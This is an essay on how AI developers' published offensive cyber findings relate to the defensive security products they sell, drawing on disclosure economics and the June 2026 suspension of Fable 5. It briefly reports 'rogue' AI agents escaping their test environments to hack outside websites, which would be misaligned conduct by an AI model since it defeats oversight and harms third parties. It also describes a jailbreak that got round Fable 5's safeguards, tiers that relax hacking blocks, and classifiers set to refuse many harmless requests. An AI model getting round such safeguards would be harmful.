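# Incentive conflicts when AI developers report offensive cyber findings and sell defensive tools

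## What do AI developers publish about hacking, and what do they sell?

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, became a large presence in computer security in 2026. They publish reports on how their models can be used for attack, covering the software flaws the models find, their scores on hacking tests, and their misuse by criminals or spies. They also sell tools that find flaws, fix them or block attacks. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

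A company that reports offensive cyber findings and also sells defensive tools has a financial interest in how alarming its reports look. It is harder to tell whether that interest changes what the reports contain, and doing so requires some knowledge of how software flaws become known.

### One flaw, from discovery to public notice

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. It is a zero-day if the software's makers do not know about it when someone finds it. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability.

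In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. The model found one in V8's compiler, which rewrites those programs to run faster, partly by leaving out safety checks that seem unnecessary. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the compiler skipped a check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler might treat the position as inside the list and omit the usual test. A malicious page could then read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. V8 confines such damage to a walled-off region of memory, but the model found a second flaw that let an attack reach memory outside it.

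At that point OpenAI had two candidate findings, which are flaws that a model has reported but nobody has checked. OpenAI's own researchers did the triage, which means checking whether a candidate is real, new and serious. They then told Google privately, and Google fixed the flaw. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The maintainer (the person or group responsible for the software) hears first, and the public hears after a fix or a deadline. The flaw now has a severity rating of "high" and a public identifier, CVE-2026-15903, from an international programme that catalogues known vulnerabilities. Many such ratings come from a scoring system called CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10.

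Google has a large staff to receive such reports. But much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code, and it is often maintained by a handful of volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year.

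Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the open-source flaws that its Claude models find, with separate counts for each stage, starting with candidates. Outside security firms review some of these, and the true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainer declines to fix. The dashboard also counts findings sent to maintainers, acknowledged by maintainers, and patched. When a headline gives the number of vulnerabilities that a model "found", it matters a good deal which stage the number comes from. One flaw can also carry three severity ratings, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer.

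The details of an unfixed flaw have to stay secret, so the dashboard also includes a commitment hash for each finding, which is a string of characters that Anthropic computes from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the text has not changed since Anthropic posted the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had the report by that date, but not that the report is correct.

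### What the developers publish

From here on, "offensive finding" means any published report of what a model can do in attack. Vulnerability counts attract the most attention. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

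By October the figure was far larger. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Anthropic put the total at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities from its partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scanning of open-source code. More than 33,000 had been rated critical or high so far. Anthropic called this a likely undercount, because only some partners had answered its survey, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. In OpenAI's largest recent claim, reported by Shao, researchers with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. Even if both companies' totals are accurate, they measure different things, because Anthropic's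 partner total is a count of flaws from a survey and OpenAI's Linux total is a count of exploits built by its own researchers.

OpenAI publishes scores on hacking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. Later benchmarks use real software. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and ExploitGym tests whether it can turn them into working exploits. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym and 39.5% on ExploitGym.

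The developer usually runs these tests itself, and the conditions can change between announcements. In August OpenAI moved ExploitGym to a new internal version and reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on it. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a listing in a software directory, cites a November score from OpenAI of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is lower than the weaker GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, so the June and November scores are evidently not comparable. Developers also publish unflattering results. On one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general-purpose model it was built on, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports.

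A developer also judges each major model against danger thresholds it wrote itself, and often publishes the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's scheme, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold for cyber capability and a Critical one above it. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, reached High. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached Critical, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI restricted access to some of its cyber abilities. These ratings rely partly on judgement. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capability in a new model, it cited expert assessments as well as test results.

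Developers publish reports of real attackers misusing their models. In November 2025, according to the news site Parameter, Anthropic reported that it had interrupted an espionage campaign in which a group with possible links to the Chinese state used its programming tool, Claude Code. Outsiders can check little of such an account because much of the evidence is in the developer's own logs. Some news about attacks is plainly unwelcome to the companies. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) describes criticism of OpenAI and other developers after "rogue" AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked outside websites.

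### What they sell

Anthropic's simplest defensive product is Claude Security. A customer connects a codebase, and Claude reads it, traces how data moves through it, re-examines each suspected flaw and suggests a patch for a person to approve. Anthropic opened the product to business customers on the Enterprise plan on 30 April (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* noted that it came in the same month as the Mythos announcement but did not use Mythos. On 21 August, Anthropic moved the scans to Mythos 5 with no charge beyond ordinary usage (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive findings and patches but never prompt Mythos directly, so they need no special vetting.

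Project Glasswing gave direct access to a chosen few. Anthropic started with eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more in June. Participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits, after which Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Input is what the model reads and output is what it writes.)

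Since 6 October Glasswing's members have been moving into the top tier of a wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Claude models on general sale block many requests that look like hacking, and the program relaxes those blocks for people whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
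| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

The Hacker News reports that on a benchmark of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards for the Defense Access tier blocked 46, while those for the Red Team Access tier blocked none. Under Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

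OpenAI's Codex Security scans code and drafts patches, as Claude Security does, and it covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. It is part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which launched on 11 May. MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* described the programme as an answer to Glasswing. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, both of which require an application. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers the GPT Cyber models, which OpenAI trains to be better at hacking and to refuse less. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2.0% even under Blue.

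OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists that model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. TrustList gives $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, which at first went only to selected Red customers. At list price, a scan that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $375 with Mythos Preview, $300 with GPT-6 Cyber and $200 with GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is cheap for one scan, but a large firm might repeat it every week across hundreds of codebases. *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, advice to buyers from the analyst firm Forrester, argues that Daybreak "raises the standard of what counts as cybersecurity and then bills you per token". It suggests budgeting from $250,000 to over $2 million for each major codebase, on top of existing tools.

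Both companies also give a lot away. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. According to OpenAI, verified government bodies pay half price for Blue and full price for Red. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits, and earlier gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Credits probably cost the giver less than their face value, and recipients learn to use the giver's products, but the credits may still be the only serious security help a small water utility gets.

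Google and Microsoft fit the pattern less well because each is also a partner of the other developers. Shao reports that Google first promoted a small, cheap model for scanning large codebases repeatedly. Through its Fairwind Program, Google now also offers vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. Both companies joined Glasswing and offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Microsoft also builds Anthropic's models into its security products and owns GitHub, whose code scanner is among the established tools that Forrester expects customers to keep.

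### Announcements and launches side by side

The table pairs the main offensive findings with the nearest launch by the same company, among the products and programmes described above.

| Date | Offensive finding | Nearest launch | Distance in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports espionage with Claude Code (Parameter) | Preview of Claude Security under an earlier name, about February 2026 | About three months |
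| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI: puzzle scores up from 27% to 76% | Codex Security preview, March 2026 | About three months |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: thousands of zero-days | Project Glasswing | Same day |
| 11 May 2026 | OpenAI credits GPT-5.4-Cyber with helping to fix over 3,000 flaws (MacRumors) | Daybreak | Same day |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: partners find over 10,000 high or critical flaws | Claude Security beta, 30 April; larger Glasswing, 2 June | Weeks |
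| 22 June 2026 | OpenAI: 85.6% on CyberGym | Full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Same day |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI: Chrome flaws, over 400 flaws in an operating system kernel | GPT-5.6-Cyber; Daybreak Blue and Red | Same day |
| By 10 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical (Campus Technology) | $1 billion in subsidised access, 3 September | About a week |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic: 129,000 verified flaws (The Hacker News) | Three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Same day |
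| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic lowers three dashboard totals, mainly because of duplicates | Three-tier program, 6 October | 27 days |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI: 81 Firefox flaws, 948 Linux exploits (Shao) | GPT-6 Cyber | Same day |

Six of the eleven findings came out on the day of a launch. The findings clearly help to advertise the products, and the companies have probably noticed. But a developer cannot report what a model can do before the model exists, and it starts selling the model at about the time it finishes testing. A scrupulous company would also want defenders to have the tool when the warning goes out. We can infer even less from findings that came out near a launch but not on the same day, because launches are so frequent. Every day from 11 May to 5 November was within 31 days of an OpenAI launch. The companies also do not always choose the date. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic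 is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Mythos's abilities first became public in March through a leaked draft. The timing therefore shows a possible conflict of interest but not distortion, which we could only establish by comparing the findings with evidence from someone else.

### The conflict defined

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on stands to gain from how that judgement comes out. A person can have one and still behave impeccably. An alarming report can also cost a developer money, for instance by bringing on government restrictions such as the export controls that hit Anthropic in June 2026. For that reason at least, the popular suspicion about developers' motives is too quick. One reader put it crudely in a comment under MacRumors' report on Daybreak, asking whether OpenAI was "writing itself its own problems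 and paychecks".

Security firms have long sold protection against dangers that they themselves describe. An AI developer that does the same also builds the model whose powers are in question and decides who may use it at full strength. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this selective access as a new centre of power in the industry. Some evidence comes from outside the developer. Maintainers rate flaws themselves, outside firms triage many of Anthropic's findings, and a US government centre has tested OpenAI's models before release. But there is still a conflict of interest, because the developer assesses the danger and sells the remedy while controlling most of the evidence that others could use to check its assessment. This evidence includes unpublished reports, test set-ups and records of misuse, which the developer sometimes has good security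 reasons to withhold.

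## Does the conflict push developers to overstate or to understate?

The conflict could push developers either way, because a frightening report can bring a developer both customers and government restrictions. Economists have long studied experts and sellers in similar positions, and their results give some idea of when to expect exaggeration or silence.

### Experts who sell the cure

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. With a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. By contrast, a shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and can judge a wine by drinking it, two examples given in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer). The buyer of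 a credence good depends on an expert who both diagnoses the problem and sells the fix.

A later review, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. In overtreatment, the customer gets an expensive repair when a cheap one would do. In undertreatment, the customer gets a cheap repair that is not enough. In overcharging, the mechanic does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. The review cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. Doctors may have other reasons to avoid surgery, but the gap is consistent with some patients buying operations they did not need.

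In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts behave honestly if three conditions hold. First, customers are alike. Second, separating diagnosis from repair costs so much that customers stay with the expert who diagnosed the problem. Third, customers can either verify which repair they received or hold the expert liable if it fails. Experts then do best by posting prices that leave them no reason to lie, for instance by earning the same margin on a cheap repair as on an expensive one.

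A developer's claim to have found a specific software flaw is fairly easy to check, because the maintainer can reproduce the flaw and read the patch. The broader claim that attackers will soon have powerful AI and that ordinary tools will not stop them is much harder to judge. A bank that buys a year of scans and suffers no break-in cannot tell whether the scans prevented one. A break-in would not prove the scans useless either, since no product stops everything. Developers often make both kinds of claim in the same announcement, and the flaws that maintainers have confirmed may lend the broader claim more credibility than they should.

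### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the true value.

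Suppose that a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that readers want to estimate it correctly. The developer wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. If readers took exact numbers at face value, the developer would add 10 to each. Readers would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would add more. The most informative arrangement that can last has two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which lead readers to estimate 15 and 65. A developer whose true figure is 30 wants readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the messages. At any other figure, it prefers the message that is true.

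If the developer wanted readers' estimate to be only 5 points too high, it could credibly send three different messages. If it wanted the estimate to be 25 or more points too high, readers could learn nothing from its messages. Readers in this model know the developer's preference, so their estimates are right on average, and the harm is the information they lose. They lose most of it at the top of the scale. Readers learn less from an alarming message than from a reassuring one because "above 30" covers a much wider range than "below 30".

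The draft announcement of Mythos that leaked in March described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", as Nolan reports. Almost nobody outside Anthropic could try the model then, so the claim was hard to check. Outsiders may be able to check such claims later, once they get access, and a developer that expects this has more reason to be careful.

### Facts that a developer can prove

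Other facts can be proved from the start, such as a score on a test that anyone could rerun. The seller cannot lie about these facts but can withhold them. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers should expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman reached a similar result in the same year. Suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers assume any silent developer has the average score, 50. Every developer with a higher score will publish it. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer except the lowest scorer has a reason to publish.

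This depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a score to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can still be the better choice if buyers are unsure. Suppose that half of all developers have not run the test. Buyers then cannot tell whether a silent developer has a bad score or no score. With the same even spread of scores, they would expect a silent developer to score about 41 on average, so developers that score below that do better to stay quiet. If only one developer in ten has not run the test, the cut-off drops to about 24. It reaches zero only when buyers are certain that every developer has a score.

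Outsiders rarely know which hacking tests an AI developer has run, on which versions of a model, or how many times. The commitment hashes on Anthropic's dashboard help a little, but they don't cover tests the developer never mentioned. A developer's silence is also harder to interpret because customers may take it as a sign that the model is weak, while regulators may take it as a sign that the model is dangerous.

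### A small model of the bias

Most real reports fall somewhere between cheap talk and proof, because outsiders check some of them some of the time. The following model is an illustration made up for this purpose and does not come from the literature. A developer knows its model's true capability, t, and reports a capability r. Each unit it reports brings a sales gain b and a regulatory or release cost g. Someone checks the report with probability p, and the penalty for an error is c times the square of the error. The developer chooses r to maximise

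(b − g)r − pc(r − t)²

A small increase in r raises the developer's benefit by b − g per unit and the expected penalty by 2pc(r − t) per unit. These rates are equal at the best report, so the bias, r − t, is (b − g)/(2pc). The units are arbitrary.

| Case | b | g | p | c | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales gain only, half of reports checked | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +2 |
| Sales gain only, every report checked | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
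| Regulatory cost exceeds sales gain | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Regulatory cost exceeds sales gain, one report in ten checked | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 2 | −5 |

Understatement is probably harder to catch than overstatement. A maintainer can discover that a bug report is false, but outsiders may not know to look for a capability that a developer never mentions. A fairly weak motive to understate could therefore cause a larger distortion than a strong motive to overstate, although nobody has measured how likely either is to be caught.

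Buyers who know the motive will discount the report. In the first case they subtract 2 and arrive at the truth, so the developer gains nothing by exaggerating. It still has to exaggerate, because buyers would read an honest report of 8 as 6. Reports are harder to interpret when buyers do not know which motive is stronger, since a report of 10 could come from a true capability of 8 in the first case or 11 in the third. If the developer is honest, a buyer who subtracts 2 will underrate the danger.

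A developer that dislikes being wrong, regardless of any penalty, behaves as though the penalty were larger. If that adds 1 to pc, the bias in the first case falls from +2 to +1. The model's main omission is that real developers make several claims at once, about different products and to different audiences.

### Customers and investors

The clearest sign that investors react to claims about AI hacking came in March 2026, when, Nolan reports, shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after the Mythos leak. One was CrowdStrike, which joined Project Glasswing the following month. Investors feared that capable AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products, as they had in February when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. An AI developer competing for security companies' customers can therefore expect investors to notice when it describes its model as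 very good at hacking. However, the fall is not evidence that Anthropic exaggerated, because the draft became public by accident and Anthropic had no listed shares to benefit.

Anthropic had gone public by November. It sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

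At a valuation of $2 trillion, a one percent rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth $20 billion to shareholders, about two-fifths of what Gartner expected the world to spend on AI cybersecurity in 2026. The incentive to impress investors may well be larger than the incentive to sell scans, and it would exist even if Anthropic sold no defensive products.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that developers need to fund enormous training costs and so mix their product releases with warnings that might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for scaring customers into a purchase. Their argument rests on motive, and they offer no way to tell a marketing scare from a sincere warning. They also describe the developers as commercially fragile, which fits Anthropic only in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic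 Files Its S-1*, finds from the company's share prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand and a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it still needed outside money.

Investors reward alarm, but they also want assurance that the company can sell its models without a disaster or a ban. Associated Press' *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) noted that Anthropic filed to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot" and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This is one commentator's reading, and it concerns the dangers of AI in general more than hacking. Lawyers also write prospectuses in flat language because the law penalises misleading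 ones. Even so, a listing evidently gives a company reasons to sound both powerful and safe.

### The price of admitting danger

Developers' own rules can discourage them from reporting a high score. Nolan reports that in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI classed as high-capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Such a rating calls for stronger safeguards and can limit sales, so a developer whose results are close to a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model falls just below it. If OpenAI feels this pressure, it does not always yield to it, since it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

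Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use, gives some idea of the costs. It has the same underlying model but much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, partly by moving staff from other teams. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It required customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists data retention among the likely reasons Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter.

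Liability also gives developers a reason to understate. If a developer announces that its model can break into banks and a criminal then uses it to break into one, the announcement will help the bank argue that the developer foresaw the harm. Courts have had little chance to decide how much such a warning should count. In the meantime, a developer's lawyers may prefer that the company say less, although silence is also legally risky if internal tests later come out in court.

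### The June 2026 suspension

Governments can do a developer much more harm, as Anthropic found within days of launching Fable 5. The company released it on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners. Relations with Washington were already poor. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration had then approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

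Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round its safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

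On Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. A formal letter followed at 5:21 pm, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

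The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's side told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

In a statement that evening, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. As the company understood it, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. After two more weeks of work, Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could all identify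 the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code that demonstrated an exploit. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Much of the security profession took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter, as quoted by SC Media, called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise called it odd that the abilities in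 Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable 5 did nothing in Amazon's examples that weaker models could not do, but the government's concern was broader. If the examples were easy, weaker models would match Fable 5 on them whatever else the jailbreak could unlock. Anthropic also said that several groups had spent thousands of hours testing for a jailbreak that opened up the model's hacking abilities broadly, and that nobody had found one. That is better evidence than the comparison, though it cannot rule out that such a jailbreak exists.

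The government seems to have started from the power of the underlying model. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe the dispute as one about how to measure the capability the jailbreak added and what to compare it with. There was no agreed scale for this.

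On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that researchers at a US government testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

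Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft runs from 0 to 4 and gives a zero to any jailbreak whose results someone could get from a public tool under similar conditions and in a reasonable time. This criterion would turn Anthropic's argument from June into a general rule. It is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but the same jailbreak would score lower each year as public models improved, even if attacks were becoming more dangerous overall.

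The suspension threatened Anthropic's planned share listing as well as a few weeks' sales. The company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the listing would have been in danger if the government could turn off the company's models whenever it saw fit. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos probably did much to set the "bar" that the official had in mind. If so, the company's candour hurt it, while OpenAI kept selling a model that could find the same flaws. It is hard to say how much of the harm came from candour, though, since the Pentagon quarrel and the expanded access list had already damaged trust.

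These events gave Anthropic's rivals a reason to describe their own models more modestly, but OpenAI still published its Chrome findings and its rating of GPT-6 Astra after the suspension. Anthropic did not become modest about Mythos either. In the post announcing the end of the controls, it says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 offers "no such unique offensive capabilities". Both statements can be true, because the two models have different safeguards. Both also help Anthropic sell Mythos 5 to vetted defenders as an exceptional tool and Fable 5 to the public as a safe one. The motives to overstate and to understate do not have to cancel out, because a developer can act on each in a different claim.

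### Developers that mean what they say

A developer can warn of AI-driven attacks and build defences against them in good faith. Someone who believes the attacks are coming will want to do both, much as a doctor who believes in a vaccine will both recommend it and give it. Anthropic's founders set out to build frontier models partly so that a safety-focused company would be the first to encounter the most dangerous capabilities. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* suggests that Project Glasswing may be an example of that strategy. The column also mentions the common complaint that ominous announcements double as marketing, and discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

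For both reasons, the author asked outsiders for their opinion. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Stamos now works for a security company, so he too has some commercial interest in the subject. In June he organised the open letter that called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good". The two views are consistent if other models were catching up as fast as he expected. Still, he stressed the danger when discussing whether to prepare, and the lack of danger when discussing a ban.

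A sincere developer and an opportunist would behave differently once raising alarm no longer benefited them. Anthropic did take some steps that put it at a real disadvantage. It briefed senior officials on Mythos's offensive abilities before announcing the model, while it was fighting the same government in court. It also kept Mythos Preview off general sale, although an opportunist might do the same to make the product look exclusive.

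Sincere developers can also be wrong. People who join a company because they think AI is dangerous may look harder for signs of danger and check what they find less carefully. As a launch date approaches, the same people may be too easily satisfied that their safeguards work. Both mistakes are honest, but a reader who sees only the published report could not tell either one from deliberate distortion.

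## What does the economics of vulnerability disclosure predict for a finder who sells protection?

Someone who finds a software flaw can harm people they have never dealt with, because thousands of companies may run the same code, and information that protects one of them can help an attacker break into another. Economists began to model this problem in the early 2000s, when security firms started paying independent researchers for flaws and selling early warnings to subscribers. Those firms were in a fairly similar position to an AI developer that finds flaws and sells defensive products.

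### A public body and a firm with subscribers

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a public body that warns everyone with a private firm that warns only its customers. It bases the public body on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which takes reports from volunteers, contacts the vendor (the company that makes the software) and later publishes a free advisory. It bases the firm on iDefense, which paid for reports and passed them to subscribers.

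The model has a go-between (the public body or the firm), a hacker, a population of software users, and a finder who would never attack anyone. The firm first sets a reward for the finder and a subscription fee for users. The finder and the hacker then decide how hard to search for a single flaw, and each user decides whether to subscribe. The cost of searching is M times the square of the effort, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

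Call the finder's effort α and the hacker's effort β, and let γ be the chance that either of them would come across the flaw without trying during the product's life. The chance that the finder gets there before the hacker is then

(α + γ) × (1 − (β + γ)/2)

The half is there because the hacker is first half the time when both find the flaw. A larger reward makes the finder search harder, which discourages the hacker, who is now more likely to find the flaw second. This is a social benefit of paying for flaws, whoever pays.

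Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and a user subscribes if the service reduces their expected loss by more than the fee. Under Kannan and Telang's assumptions, the most profitable fee attracts only the third of users with the most to lose.

### Why leaking pays

After warning its subscribers, the firm can tell the vendor and publish the flaw responsibly, in which case other users are in danger only if the hacker finds the same flaw independently. Or it can publish the details without safeguards, which Kannan and Telang call leaking, and the hacker can then attack everyone who has not subscribed. The firm can leak without dealing with criminals, and according to Kannan and Telang, the law at the time attached no liability to leaking.

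Suppose a company that has not subscribed has a 10% chance of losing $1 million to an attack. Full protection is worth $100,000 to it. If a leak raises the chance to 30%, the same protection is worth $300,000, and the firm that leaked can charge more for it.

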